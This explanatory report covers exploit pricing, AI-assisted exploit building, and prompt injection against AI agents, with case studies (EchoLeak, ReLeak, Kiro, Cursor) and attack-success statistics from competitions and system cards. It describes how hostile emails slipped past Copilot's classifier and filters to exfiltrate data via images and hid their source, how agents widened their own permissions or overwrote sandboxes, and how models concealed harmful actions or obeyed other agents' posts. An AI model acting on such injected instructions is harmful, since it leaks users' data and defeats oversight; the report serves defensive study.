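Another edition of *What Is a Bug Worth?* adds that a flaw, a working exploit, a full chain and the resulting access are four different products. Leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, price access to an email inbox at $10,000 to $75,000. Crowdfense's 2024 price for an exploit against Outlook, Microsoft's email program, was $300,000, less than a twentieth of its highest iPhone price. An intelligence service that wants one person's correspondence may therefore have much cheaper options than the most expensive attacks on a broker's list.

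Spyware companies also spread the cost of an exploit over many victims, so a government can use an exploit chain without buying the whole thing. According to a leaked 2016 price list, NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for ten iPhone or Android targets, which comes to $115,000 per phone. A customer could then add 100 more targets for $800,000, or $8,000 each.

### Rewards for reporting a flaw

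Another check on the brokers' prices comes from the prizes at Pwn2Own, a series of contests run by TrendAI in which researchers attack fully updated devices for cash and the makers then get details of the flaws. *Edge Under Siege* compares prizes of $150,000 to $250,000 for taking over a phone with Crowdfense's $5 million to $7 million, and puts the difference at about 20 to 40 times. For home routers, it puts the difference at only two to five times.

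Both ranges are approximate. Crowdfense's highest phone offer is 47 times the lowest phone prize, and its $50,000 router offer is about 17 times the lowest router prize, $3,000. The phone comparison also uses Crowdfense's zero-click prices, while the contest category accepts any full chain against an iPhone or Pixel. The phone prizes are about 8 to 23 times smaller than Crowdfense's one-click prices.

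Contest winners also receive public credit and a guarantee that the maker will fix the flaw, so they aren't selling the same thing as people who sell to brokers. TrendAI makes this point too, and notes that brokers pay more because the flaw stays secret. It mainly argues that exploits for office firewalls and similar equipment are cheap for what they do, since Crowdfense offered about $100,000 for them even though one exploit can give a spy access to hundreds of organisations. TrendAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security to organisations that own such equipment, but the example still shows that a lower-priced exploit doesn't necessarily do less damage.

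Brokers' prices are much closer to Apple's own rewards than to Pwn2Own's. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to those in mercenary spyware, and that Apple said bonuses could more than double it again. Crowdfense's iPhone offer is 2.5 to 3.5 times the basic reward and less than twice the reward with the largest bonuses. A researcher who is unsure a broker will pay the full price, and would rather not help hack strangers, might reasonably sell to Apple.

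### Pressure from AI

In August 2026, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of the security company XBOW built a chain of exploits that runs an attacker's code on a Windows computer when its user opens a web page in Chrome. Dolan-Gavitt directed AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and finished in six days. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. XBOW reported the flaws to Google, which fixed them and paid its top reward of $250,000.

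The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) puts the AI charges for those six days at about $40,000. That is less than 3% of what Crowdfense offered for a desktop Chrome chain in 2024, though it excludes salaries and the months of earlier work. XBOW had started on the challenge in January, and its first complete chain took two months. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit, while people chose the targets, questioned the results and decided which parts to combine. An attacker with that experience can now do in about a week, using a model anyone can buy, what used to take a team most of a year, though an attacker without it could not expect to do it in six days.

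Anthropic reported on a more capable model in October. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built, with little or no action by the victim. The five differ considerably in what they need and what they achieve:

- The Chrome chain runs code on a Mac after one visit to a web page.
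- The Safari chain also needs one visit, and lets a website read data from other sites where the user is logged in.
- The Android chain copies data from a locked phone, but the attacker must have the phone in hand.
- The Windows chain needs no action by a user, but it only crashes a server.
- The Linux chain takes full control of a server over the network without any user action, provided the server runs a particular networking feature.

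None of these is a zero-click attack on a phone, the product at the top of brokers' lists. The nearest AI-assisted example is still Calif's attack on WeChat. Anthropic reported all the flaws, and the makers have fixed them. Anthropic says the work took some initial prompting and little human involvement, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) notes that the company does not say what people did at each step. Google has fixed 62 flaws that Anthropic reported in Chrome, all of high or critical severity, and 13 of them allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox.

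Finding a flaw has become cheap even for people without a laboratory's budget. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes asking seven generally available models to find one critical flaw in Chrome's code. No model found it in May, one found it for $43 in July, and one found it in 13 minutes for about $4 in September. Xint sells vulnerability testing and knew that the flaw was there, which an attacker would not. Turning a flaw into a finished exploit also takes much more work. But whatever else an attack would cost, finding this flaw became about ten times cheaper in two months.

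Cheaper discovery should increase the supply of exploits and push prices down. It may also shorten each exploit's life, because defenders use the same models. d'Antoine calls a zero-day exploit in heavily searched software a "half-day", because a buyer has to assume that somebody with a frontier model will find the flaw soon. A rival may already have the same exploit, and a seller who used another company's AI to find it may have revealed it. Some customers may also decide they can produce their own. d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many half-days and too few.

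She concludes that customers should decide faster and that half-days are still worth buying. Both conclusions favor sellers, and her employer, Margin Research, works in this trade, but her reasoning doesn't depend on that interest. If exploits last half as long, a customer who needs continuous access must buy twice as many, so total spending could rise even as the price of each exploit falls.

*The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security vendor AISLE, argues the opposite. AISLE contends that different tools find different flaws, and that each better model makes new flaws discoverable without exhausting the supply. Years of automated testing did not find every flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and brokers' prices kept rising while the tools improved. On this account, prices rise for whatever remains scarce.

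Much of this disagreement depends on how often separate searches find the same flaw. If they do so often, a secret exploit won't stay secret for long. Google already knew about a flaw that XBOW used in a version of its chain, so the team had to replace it with a spare. NSO and Project Zero may also have found the same iMessage flaw in 2019. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and both involved software that many capable people were searching.

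We can't yet answer the question from brokers' prices, because the latest offer in the table dates from August 2025. Makers' rewards have both fallen and risen. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google cut its rewards for Chrome flaws, then partly restored them in October 2026, quadrupling the base rates for memory safety flaws.

### From a surveillance company to thieves

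Criminals also buy exploits, in a faster and less reliable market. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of zero-day advertisements on criminal forums between January and October 2026. Some deals closed in under six hours. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers, and WordPress, which runs many websites, for 15%. One seller advertised a way to take over a Google account after one click on a link. A quarter of the advertisements promised that the exploit worked on current versions of the software, but BI.ZONE gives no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

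The iPhone exploit kit Coruna, a much more expensive product, also ended up with thieves. It contained 23 exploits in five full chains, for iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. A victim had to load a web page, so these were not zero-click attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three groups of users in 2025.

In February Google captured parts of the kit while a customer of a surveillance company was using it. In the summer it appeared on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group used it only against selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year it was on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, which attacked vulnerable iPhones in any location and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. The security company iVerify estimated that this last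 wave alone may have compromised at least 42,000 iPhones.

The change in targeting fits the change in the exploits' value. A customer who has paid for a secret exploit has good reason to use it sparingly, since each use risks exposing it. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) notes that Apple had already patched all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna in use, so the thieves had little secrecy to protect. They could attack as many people as possible and rely on some of them not having updated their phones. Two of the flaws had been zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a zero-click campaign against iPhones that the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Flaws from that campaign reached ordinary thieves only about two years later.

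The kit did not work on up-to-date iPhones, and it stopped if Apple's Lockdown Mode was on. Google warns that the groups now have techniques they can reuse with newer flaws, which would make their next kit cheaper to build. Google suspects there is an active market in second-hand exploits but could not establish how Coruna changed hands. It is not known how much the spies and the thieves paid for it, if anything.

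## How can a message take control of an agent that only reads it?

Unlike the exploits that brokers sell, an attack on an agent may not depend on a programming mistake. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as parts of the same stream of text, and nothing forces it to treat only the request as an instruction.

### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an agent when the plumber is coming. The application searches the mailbox and combines the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's question and the emails it found into one text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the whole sequence to the model. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and anything in the sequence can influence that answer, whoever wrote it.

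Developers can put markers around the emails and train the model to prioritize the user's request. Both help, but the markers are just more tokens, and training only makes the model tend to follow that priority, which no other part of the system enforces. A phone's processor, by contrast, can prevent anything stored in memory reserved for data from running, so an attacker has to find a way around that protection.

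A strict boundary would also make agents less useful. If the plumber emails to ask for a postcode, a user who has told the agent to arrange the visit wants it to reply with one. Whether a sentence in an email should count as an instruction depends on what the user would want, and the model has to judge that partly from text an attacker may have written.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this problem and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". It showed that someone with no access to the model could plant instructions where the model would later retrieve them, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion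 tools and on applications they had built. These individual examples show that such attacks were possible in 2023, but not how often they worked.

They also noticed that an attacker might only have to state a goal, since the model could work out the steps itself, whereas an exploit for a phone has to specify every step. The likely targets they named include email assistants, which can read a hostile message and then send mail, and automated spam detection, which might process the message before any person sees it.

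The software developer Simon Willison coined the older term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, an attack on databases. In that attack, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and carefully chosen text becomes part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable method for language models. Models can learn to resist many injections, but they can't *reliably* tell instructions apart by where they came from, as Willison later wrote. A few days earlier, in a post on the EchoLeak attack described below, he had overstated this slightly by calling models "incapable of considering the source of the tokens" (Willison, 2025).

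### Three conditions for data theft

A model that follows a hostile instruction only produces text. Harm begins when other software acts on that text, for example by sending a message or opening a web address. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send data out.

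An agent that reads an inbox usually meets all three conditions. The mailbox is full of private data, and strangers can add text to it by sending an email. For the third condition, Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click, so an agent that isn't allowed to send email may still be able to send data out.

Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of attack on products already in use, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the attack used to send data out. After such a fix, the model might still follow the hostile instruction, but it could no longer send the data to the attacker that way.

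This works less well when users combine tools from several makers, since no maker controls the whole combination. The combination may also change after a user has approved it, so the user might have to check again for Willison's conditions. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that the security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data.

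The three conditions apply only to theft. An agent without an outward channel can't leak anything, but a hostile message might still get it to mislead its user or, if it has permission, delete files. Greshake and colleagues found in tests that a chatbot could summarize its sources wrongly and search for evidence to support a claim the attacker had planted.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers questions using an employee's mailbox, files and chats. The security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) described Aim's research. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later reconstructed the case from public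 information, without reproducing the attack.

The attacker needed no account at the victim's organisation and no malicious attachment. An email of ordinary text from any address was enough, provided that it got past four safeguards:

1. A classifier screened incoming content for injections before it reached the model. It took the email for normal business correspondence.
2. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It missed some of the forms a link can take.
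3. A rule in the chat window limited where images could come from. The approved list included a Microsoft service that would pass requests on to outside servers, so displaying the answer was enough to send data out.
4. Copilot normally mentions the sources behind an answer. The attack suppressed any mention of the email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Copilot could only read and reply, and could not send email on its own, but it could still leak data through the window where it displayed its answer. EchoLeak shows that a read-only setting does not by itself prevent leaks, though it is not evidence that Dots, whose background tools are read-only, have a similar flaw.

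An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, the text the model was processing at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the chat history, any emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The context didn't contain everything the employee could open, but the attacker could rely on Copilot to select the most sensitive part. As far as Ravia's team knew, neither an administrator's settings nor the employee's caution would have prevented the attack.

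Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, interviewed Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim. Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. It finished the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss thought the fix took very long, partly because the flaw was new and Aim had to explain it to several teams at Microsoft.

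Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST gave it 7.5. According to the record in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data. NIST disagreed on both points.

No one has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. CISA recorded no exploitation three days after the announcement, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Microsoft is probably best placed to know because it runs the service, but a theft that concealed its source would have been easy to miss.

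Sources disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's 14 earlier cases. Ravia's narrower claim seems fair, that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or tightly limited what could be stolen.

### What "zero-click" means for Copilot

The attack ran only when the employee asked Copilot something and Copilot retrieved the hostile email to answer. Both technical accounts describe retrieval this way, and Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally, for instance to summarize recent emails. In Goldman's article, Gruss says that Copilot scans emails in the background, which could give the impression that delivery alone was enough.

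EchoLeak is therefore a case of background retrieval. The sender could not choose when Copilot would read the email, and an employee who never used Copilot was not at risk. Copilot also had to select the email as relevant to the employee's question. Ravia's team got it to do so for questions on various topics, but did not publish how often this worked.

"Zero-click" here means that the victim never has to open the attacker's message or click on anything in it. Both severity scores likewise list the attack as requiring no user interaction. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that sets off the attack, whereas a zero-click attack on a phone requires even less. For somebody who uses Copilot every day, the difference is probably small, because they would have asked the question anyway.

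In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced on 3 December that the same team, now part of Cato Networks, had since found three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that each again began with an unopened email, which Copilot retrieved when the user made a legitimate request. The data left through an image, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, even though Microsoft's documentation described the environment for running code as closed to outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

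Two other attacks on Copilot worked only if the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that carried the attacker's instructions. *Reprompt*, by the data security company Varonis, describes one against the consumer version of Copilot, in which the data theft could continue after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar attack on the business version that could reach the victim's email, calendar and files. It has also been patched.

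Reprompt, SearchLeak and EchoLeak each depended on one action by the user. For Reprompt and SearchLeak it was clicking a link, and for EchoLeak it was asking Copilot a question. The important difference is that a link from a stranger gives the user some reason to be suspicious, even if it leads to a Microsoft site, while asking Copilot to summarize this week's emails gives none.

### Browser and coding agents

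In July 2026, researchers published a cluster of attacks on other kinds of agents. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest, states that the way in was always content the agent had read. This is true of some of the attacks:

- **Kiro**, a coding tool from Amazon's cloud business. A web page that Kiro read could make it change its own settings and start a program chosen by the attacker. Amazon has fixed the flaw.
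- **Cursor**, another coding tool. Researchers found two zero-click flaws, both rated 9.8, through which hostile content could get past the tool's sandbox and run code on a developer's computer.
- **Agent data injection**, a type of attack that a research paper demonstrated on several coding and browser agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The hostile instructions were in material that looked like trusted background information, which suggests that labelling content by source only works if an attacker can't imitate the label.

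Other attacks from that month began elsewhere:

- **Claude for Chrome**, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read Gmail, documents and calendars. The user must already have installed the rogue extension, and as The Hacker News (2026) points out, the default mode still asks the user for approval.
- **ChatGPT's agent builder**. One click on a phishing link could create a new agent that had access to the victim's connected services and did not ask for approval.
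- **A poisoned model**. Three people at the security company Semgrep needed about an hour and less than £75 to train a freely downloadable model to write code with a hidden security hole. The Next Web groups this with the others, though nobody has to send the victim a message at all.

The severity rating of the Claude for Chrome flaw also depended on a single setting. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 for users who had let the assistant act without asking. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and it still worked in the version current on 7 July.

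### Phone exploits and injections compared

Gruss described EchoLeak as the AI-agent equivalent of a zero-click attack on a phone. Victims experience the two similarly, but the attacks differ in most ways that matter to an attacker or a defender.

| | Zero-click phone exploit | Injection against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Specialist knowledge of memory and hardware | Ordinary language, though getting past a product's filters can take months of study |
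| Reliability | Fairly predictable on a given phone and software version | Can vary between attempts, even with the same message |
| Portability | Often tied to one system version or phone model | The idea carries over to many products, the outward channel often does not |
| Traces left | Crash records and program names in the phone's logs | A readable message, and records held mostly by the provider |
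| Repair | Removes the particular flaw once each owner has installed the update | Can reach every user at once, but usually closes one route only |

The difference in skill is smaller than it first appears. Greshake and colleagues argued that injections take less technical skill, money and knowledge of the target than other attacks on machine learning systems. That is probably true of a simple injection against an unprotected agent. But Aim spent three months on Copilot, which is not far from the 18 weeks Google Project Zero spent on the Pixel 9, though we don't know how many people at Aim were involved. Much of Aim's effort went into getting past Microsoft's safeguards, and some of that was conventional web security work.

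The gap in effort between a prompt injection and a phone exploit widens after discovery. Anyone with an email account can send a working injection and adapt it by rewriting a few sentences. Thieves can reuse a phone exploit too, as they did with Coruna, but they need somebody who can keep it working as the phone's software changes.

Injections are less predictable than exploits, because a language model doesn't do exactly the same thing every time. Willison argues that this also makes defences unreliable, since a developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in emails but can't be confident that this will work every time and for every phrasing. He regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure, because an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who needs a particular person's data on a particular day can't count on repeated attempts, and might prefer a phone exploit. How often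 injections succeed depends heavily on the agent and the test.

Only some of what makes these attacks work carries over to other targets. NSO and Project Zero had to rework their phone exploits for newer software or models. Ravia expects other assistants that combine a language model with untrusted content to share Copilot's basic weakness, and the range of products on Willison's list supports this. The complete EchoLeak attack would be much harder to reuse, because it relied on gaps in Microsoft's own filters and on a service that Microsoft had approved.

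An injection can leave evidence that is easier to read than a phone exploit's. Beer never recovered the encrypted final stage of BLASTPASS, whereas a hostile email is text and may still be in the mailbox afterwards. But the victim may not know to look for it. EchoLeak hid its source from the user, and an agent with permission to delete mail could remove the message. In the Reprompt attack, most of the instructions came later from the attacker's server, so Varonis warns that monitoring tools on the victim's computer would not catch them.

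Repairs can reach users of an online agent faster than they reach phone owners. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and then protected every customer at once. Pixel owners waited more than six months for the Dolby decoder fix and then had to install it. But the decoder fix corrected the faulty code, whereas the Copilot fixes left the model reading instructions and data in one stream. ReLeak is good evidence that this leaves Copilot open to further attacks, because the same researchers got data out of it again after Microsoft had repaired and reinforced it.

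### What the attacker gains

The clearest difference from phones is how much access a successful attack gives. The Pixel chain gave the attacker control of the whole phone, including apps that had nothing to do with voice messages. An injection gives the attacker only the agent's own permissions. If an agent can read only a calendar, a hostile message can't make it read the user's email, even if the model follows every instruction in the message.

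The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can access, so some injections are nearly worthless to an attacker and others are very serious. Copilot works with its user's access, so the SearchLeak attack would in effect have given an outsider whatever that user could see. Varonis mentions salary information, acquisition plans and the one-time codes that protect other accounts. With those codes, an attacker could go beyond the agent's permissions and log in elsewhere as the victim. An attacker who reached a junior employee's Copilot would presumably find less than one who reached the finance director's.

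An injection's influence also usually ends with the conversation, unless the agent has stored something from it in memory, whereas spyware can stay on a phone and keep recording. A phone owner can't reduce in advance what an attacker with that much control would get, but an agent's owner can, by disconnecting an account or withdrawing the permission to send.

The limit holds only as long as the surrounding software enforces it. Kiro could edit the settings that determined which programs it could start, so instructions on a web page could make it widen its own permissions and then use them. Cursor's agent could overwrite part of the sandbox that was meant to contain it. Both are conventional software security flaws, and makers can fix them completely. Until they do, a few sentences on a web page can give an attacker nearly as much control over a developer's computer as a phone exploit gives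 over a phone.

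## How often do such attacks succeed against current agents in tests?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Published rates for models released in 2025 and 2026 range from 0% to nearly 80%. Both the models and the tests differ a lot, and a rate means little unless the reader knows how many tries the attackers had and exactly what they were attacking.

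The most detailed public results come from a competition held by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

### How the competition worked

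Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies, some of which had models in the test. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs such as online shopping, healthcare and finance. In 15 it wrote and edited code, and in the other eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The website hid the models' names, so participants didn't know whose model they were attacking.

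Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task and had one place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement. The participant wrote that text to try to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

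In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer concealed it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed the attack. Gray Swan required concealment because users tend to see only the final answer. Most agents also keep a log of their actions, but it is usually too long and complicated for a person to check properly. Both checks applied in 32 scenarios. Only the action was checked in seven others and only the answer in two, so the total includes some successes that were not tested for concealment.

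This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the final answer, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed this check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, usually with some sign of this in its answer. The higher figure is the relevant one for a user whose data has been stolen, though a visible sign at least lets them respond.

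### Results by model and type of agent

In the competition, attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rates against Anthropic's two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more robust.

Even the best model looks weaker when successes are counted by scenario instead of by attempt. In the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of them. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, which suggests the participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

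More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation of −0.31. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist attacks better. How a company trains its models therefore seems to matter more than how capable they are.

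Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents, which included the competition's email assistants. The rate was 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The test design may explain part of the difference. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, whereas a language model simulated some of the tools in the tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training material. If so, more realistic email scenarios might also have produced lower rates.

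Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to this order. Attacks succeeded against it in 16.2% of computer-use attempts, nearly double its rate for tool use. A single average therefore does not show where that model was weakest.

### Attacks that carry over between models

To test how often injections that work on one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and reran them against all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

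In the rerun, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been available to participants. That is about a third of its predecessor's rate and an early sign of progress.

Attacks transferred between models mostly in one direction. The 44 sampled attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked against Claude Opus 4.5. Presumably, weaker models fall for simple attacks that better-trained models have learned to resist, while an attack that gets past the best training exploits a weakness most models share. A sender usually can't tell which model reads a given inbox, but these results suggest that this protects the recipient less than one might hope.

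Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models, though not necessarily all 21 scenarios on any single model. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions, and they argue for defences outside the model as well as better training.

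A successful attack did not always work again on the same model, though at least half of the reruns succeeded for the Claude and GPT models. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model in this experiment, so a single failure doesn't prove that a model would resist the same message next time.

### How far the results apply to real attacks

Participants had information that a real attacker would have to guess or find out first. They could read the whole conversation before the attack and see which tools the agent had already used. They also knew the exact action they had to cause, down to details such as which email to change. Gray Swan also asked the AI companies to switch off any filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, to test the models alone.

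In other ways, the competition was harder than a real attack. Participants could put text in only one place, and the agent had one turn to act on it, though it could use several tools in that turn. The competition did not test attackers who write repeatedly to the same person and adapt each message to the last reply.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn and warn against treating them as real-world success rates. That makes sense given how much the participants knew, but a skilled attacker could still exceed these rates. The participants ranged from beginners to experts, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Participants could also revise their drafts after seeing the agent's response, and each draft counted as an attempt. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 13% of those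 submissions succeeded, four times the overall rate.

Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret. It probably doesn't explain the large differences, because most models faced a similar number of participants, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of participants and the success rate.

### Email agents in use

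*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of email agents, shows how much the quality of an attack matters. It tested real applications as well as agents in controlled conditions. The attacker knew only the victim's email address and could only send an email, which is a much weaker position than the competition's participants had and much closer to that of an ordinary stranger.

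In one study of email agents, existing types of injection succeeded 4.6% to 8.1% of the time. Attacks then developed specifically for email agents succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.5%) on four toolkits for building agents. Someone who saw only the first results would have concluded that the agents resisted more than nine attacks in ten.

Wu and colleagues also tested 63 real email applications, in 870 combinations with different language models and email services. They hijacked every application, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. Depending on what the agent was allowed to do, an attacker could steal private information, send phishing emails from the victim's account, make the agent mislead its user or disrupt the mailbox.

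The result for real applications is more worrying because it includes whatever protections their makers had added. The attacks worked against every application, but not necessarily on every attempt, and the applications varied in how much harm a hijacked agent could do. The study dates from 2025, so it doesn't show how newer models would respond to the same attacks. Most of the general-purpose defences it tested did little to stop the attacks, but an extra check designed for this type of attack blocked them effectively.

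Wu and colleagues reported their findings to 67 vendors. Twenty-two formally acknowledged the risk, and the research has so far led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. A vendor's silence could mean that it disagreed, fixed the problem quietly or never read the report, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many applications are now safe.

### What newer models have changed

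The Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 models in the competition are several versions old. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the companies' latest models. Results for the models in between show substantial progress, but they come from tests that differ in important ways.

AI companies publish many of these results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes results from later rounds of Gray Swan's competition. VentureBeat reported on the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the vendor Digital Applied (2026) reported on the June card for Claude Fable 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure for GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same generation as Astra. In the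 table, "adaptive" means the attacker changes the attack in response to the model's defences.

| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
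| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts per scenario, with safeguards | 8.5% | OpenAI |
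| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection, apparently the same automated test | 2.87% | Cross |

The best evidence of progress is the fall in attack success rate from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, because Gray Swan tested both models with the same 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 rounds. Some of the fall may come from safeguards around the model, since Astra was tested with them switched on. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

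OpenAI also tested how its agents respond to instructions left by other agents. Each agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board, where posts urged it to, for example, disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of trials. GPT-6 Astra read or used the board in 27% of trials but never followed the harmful instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't describe normal use.

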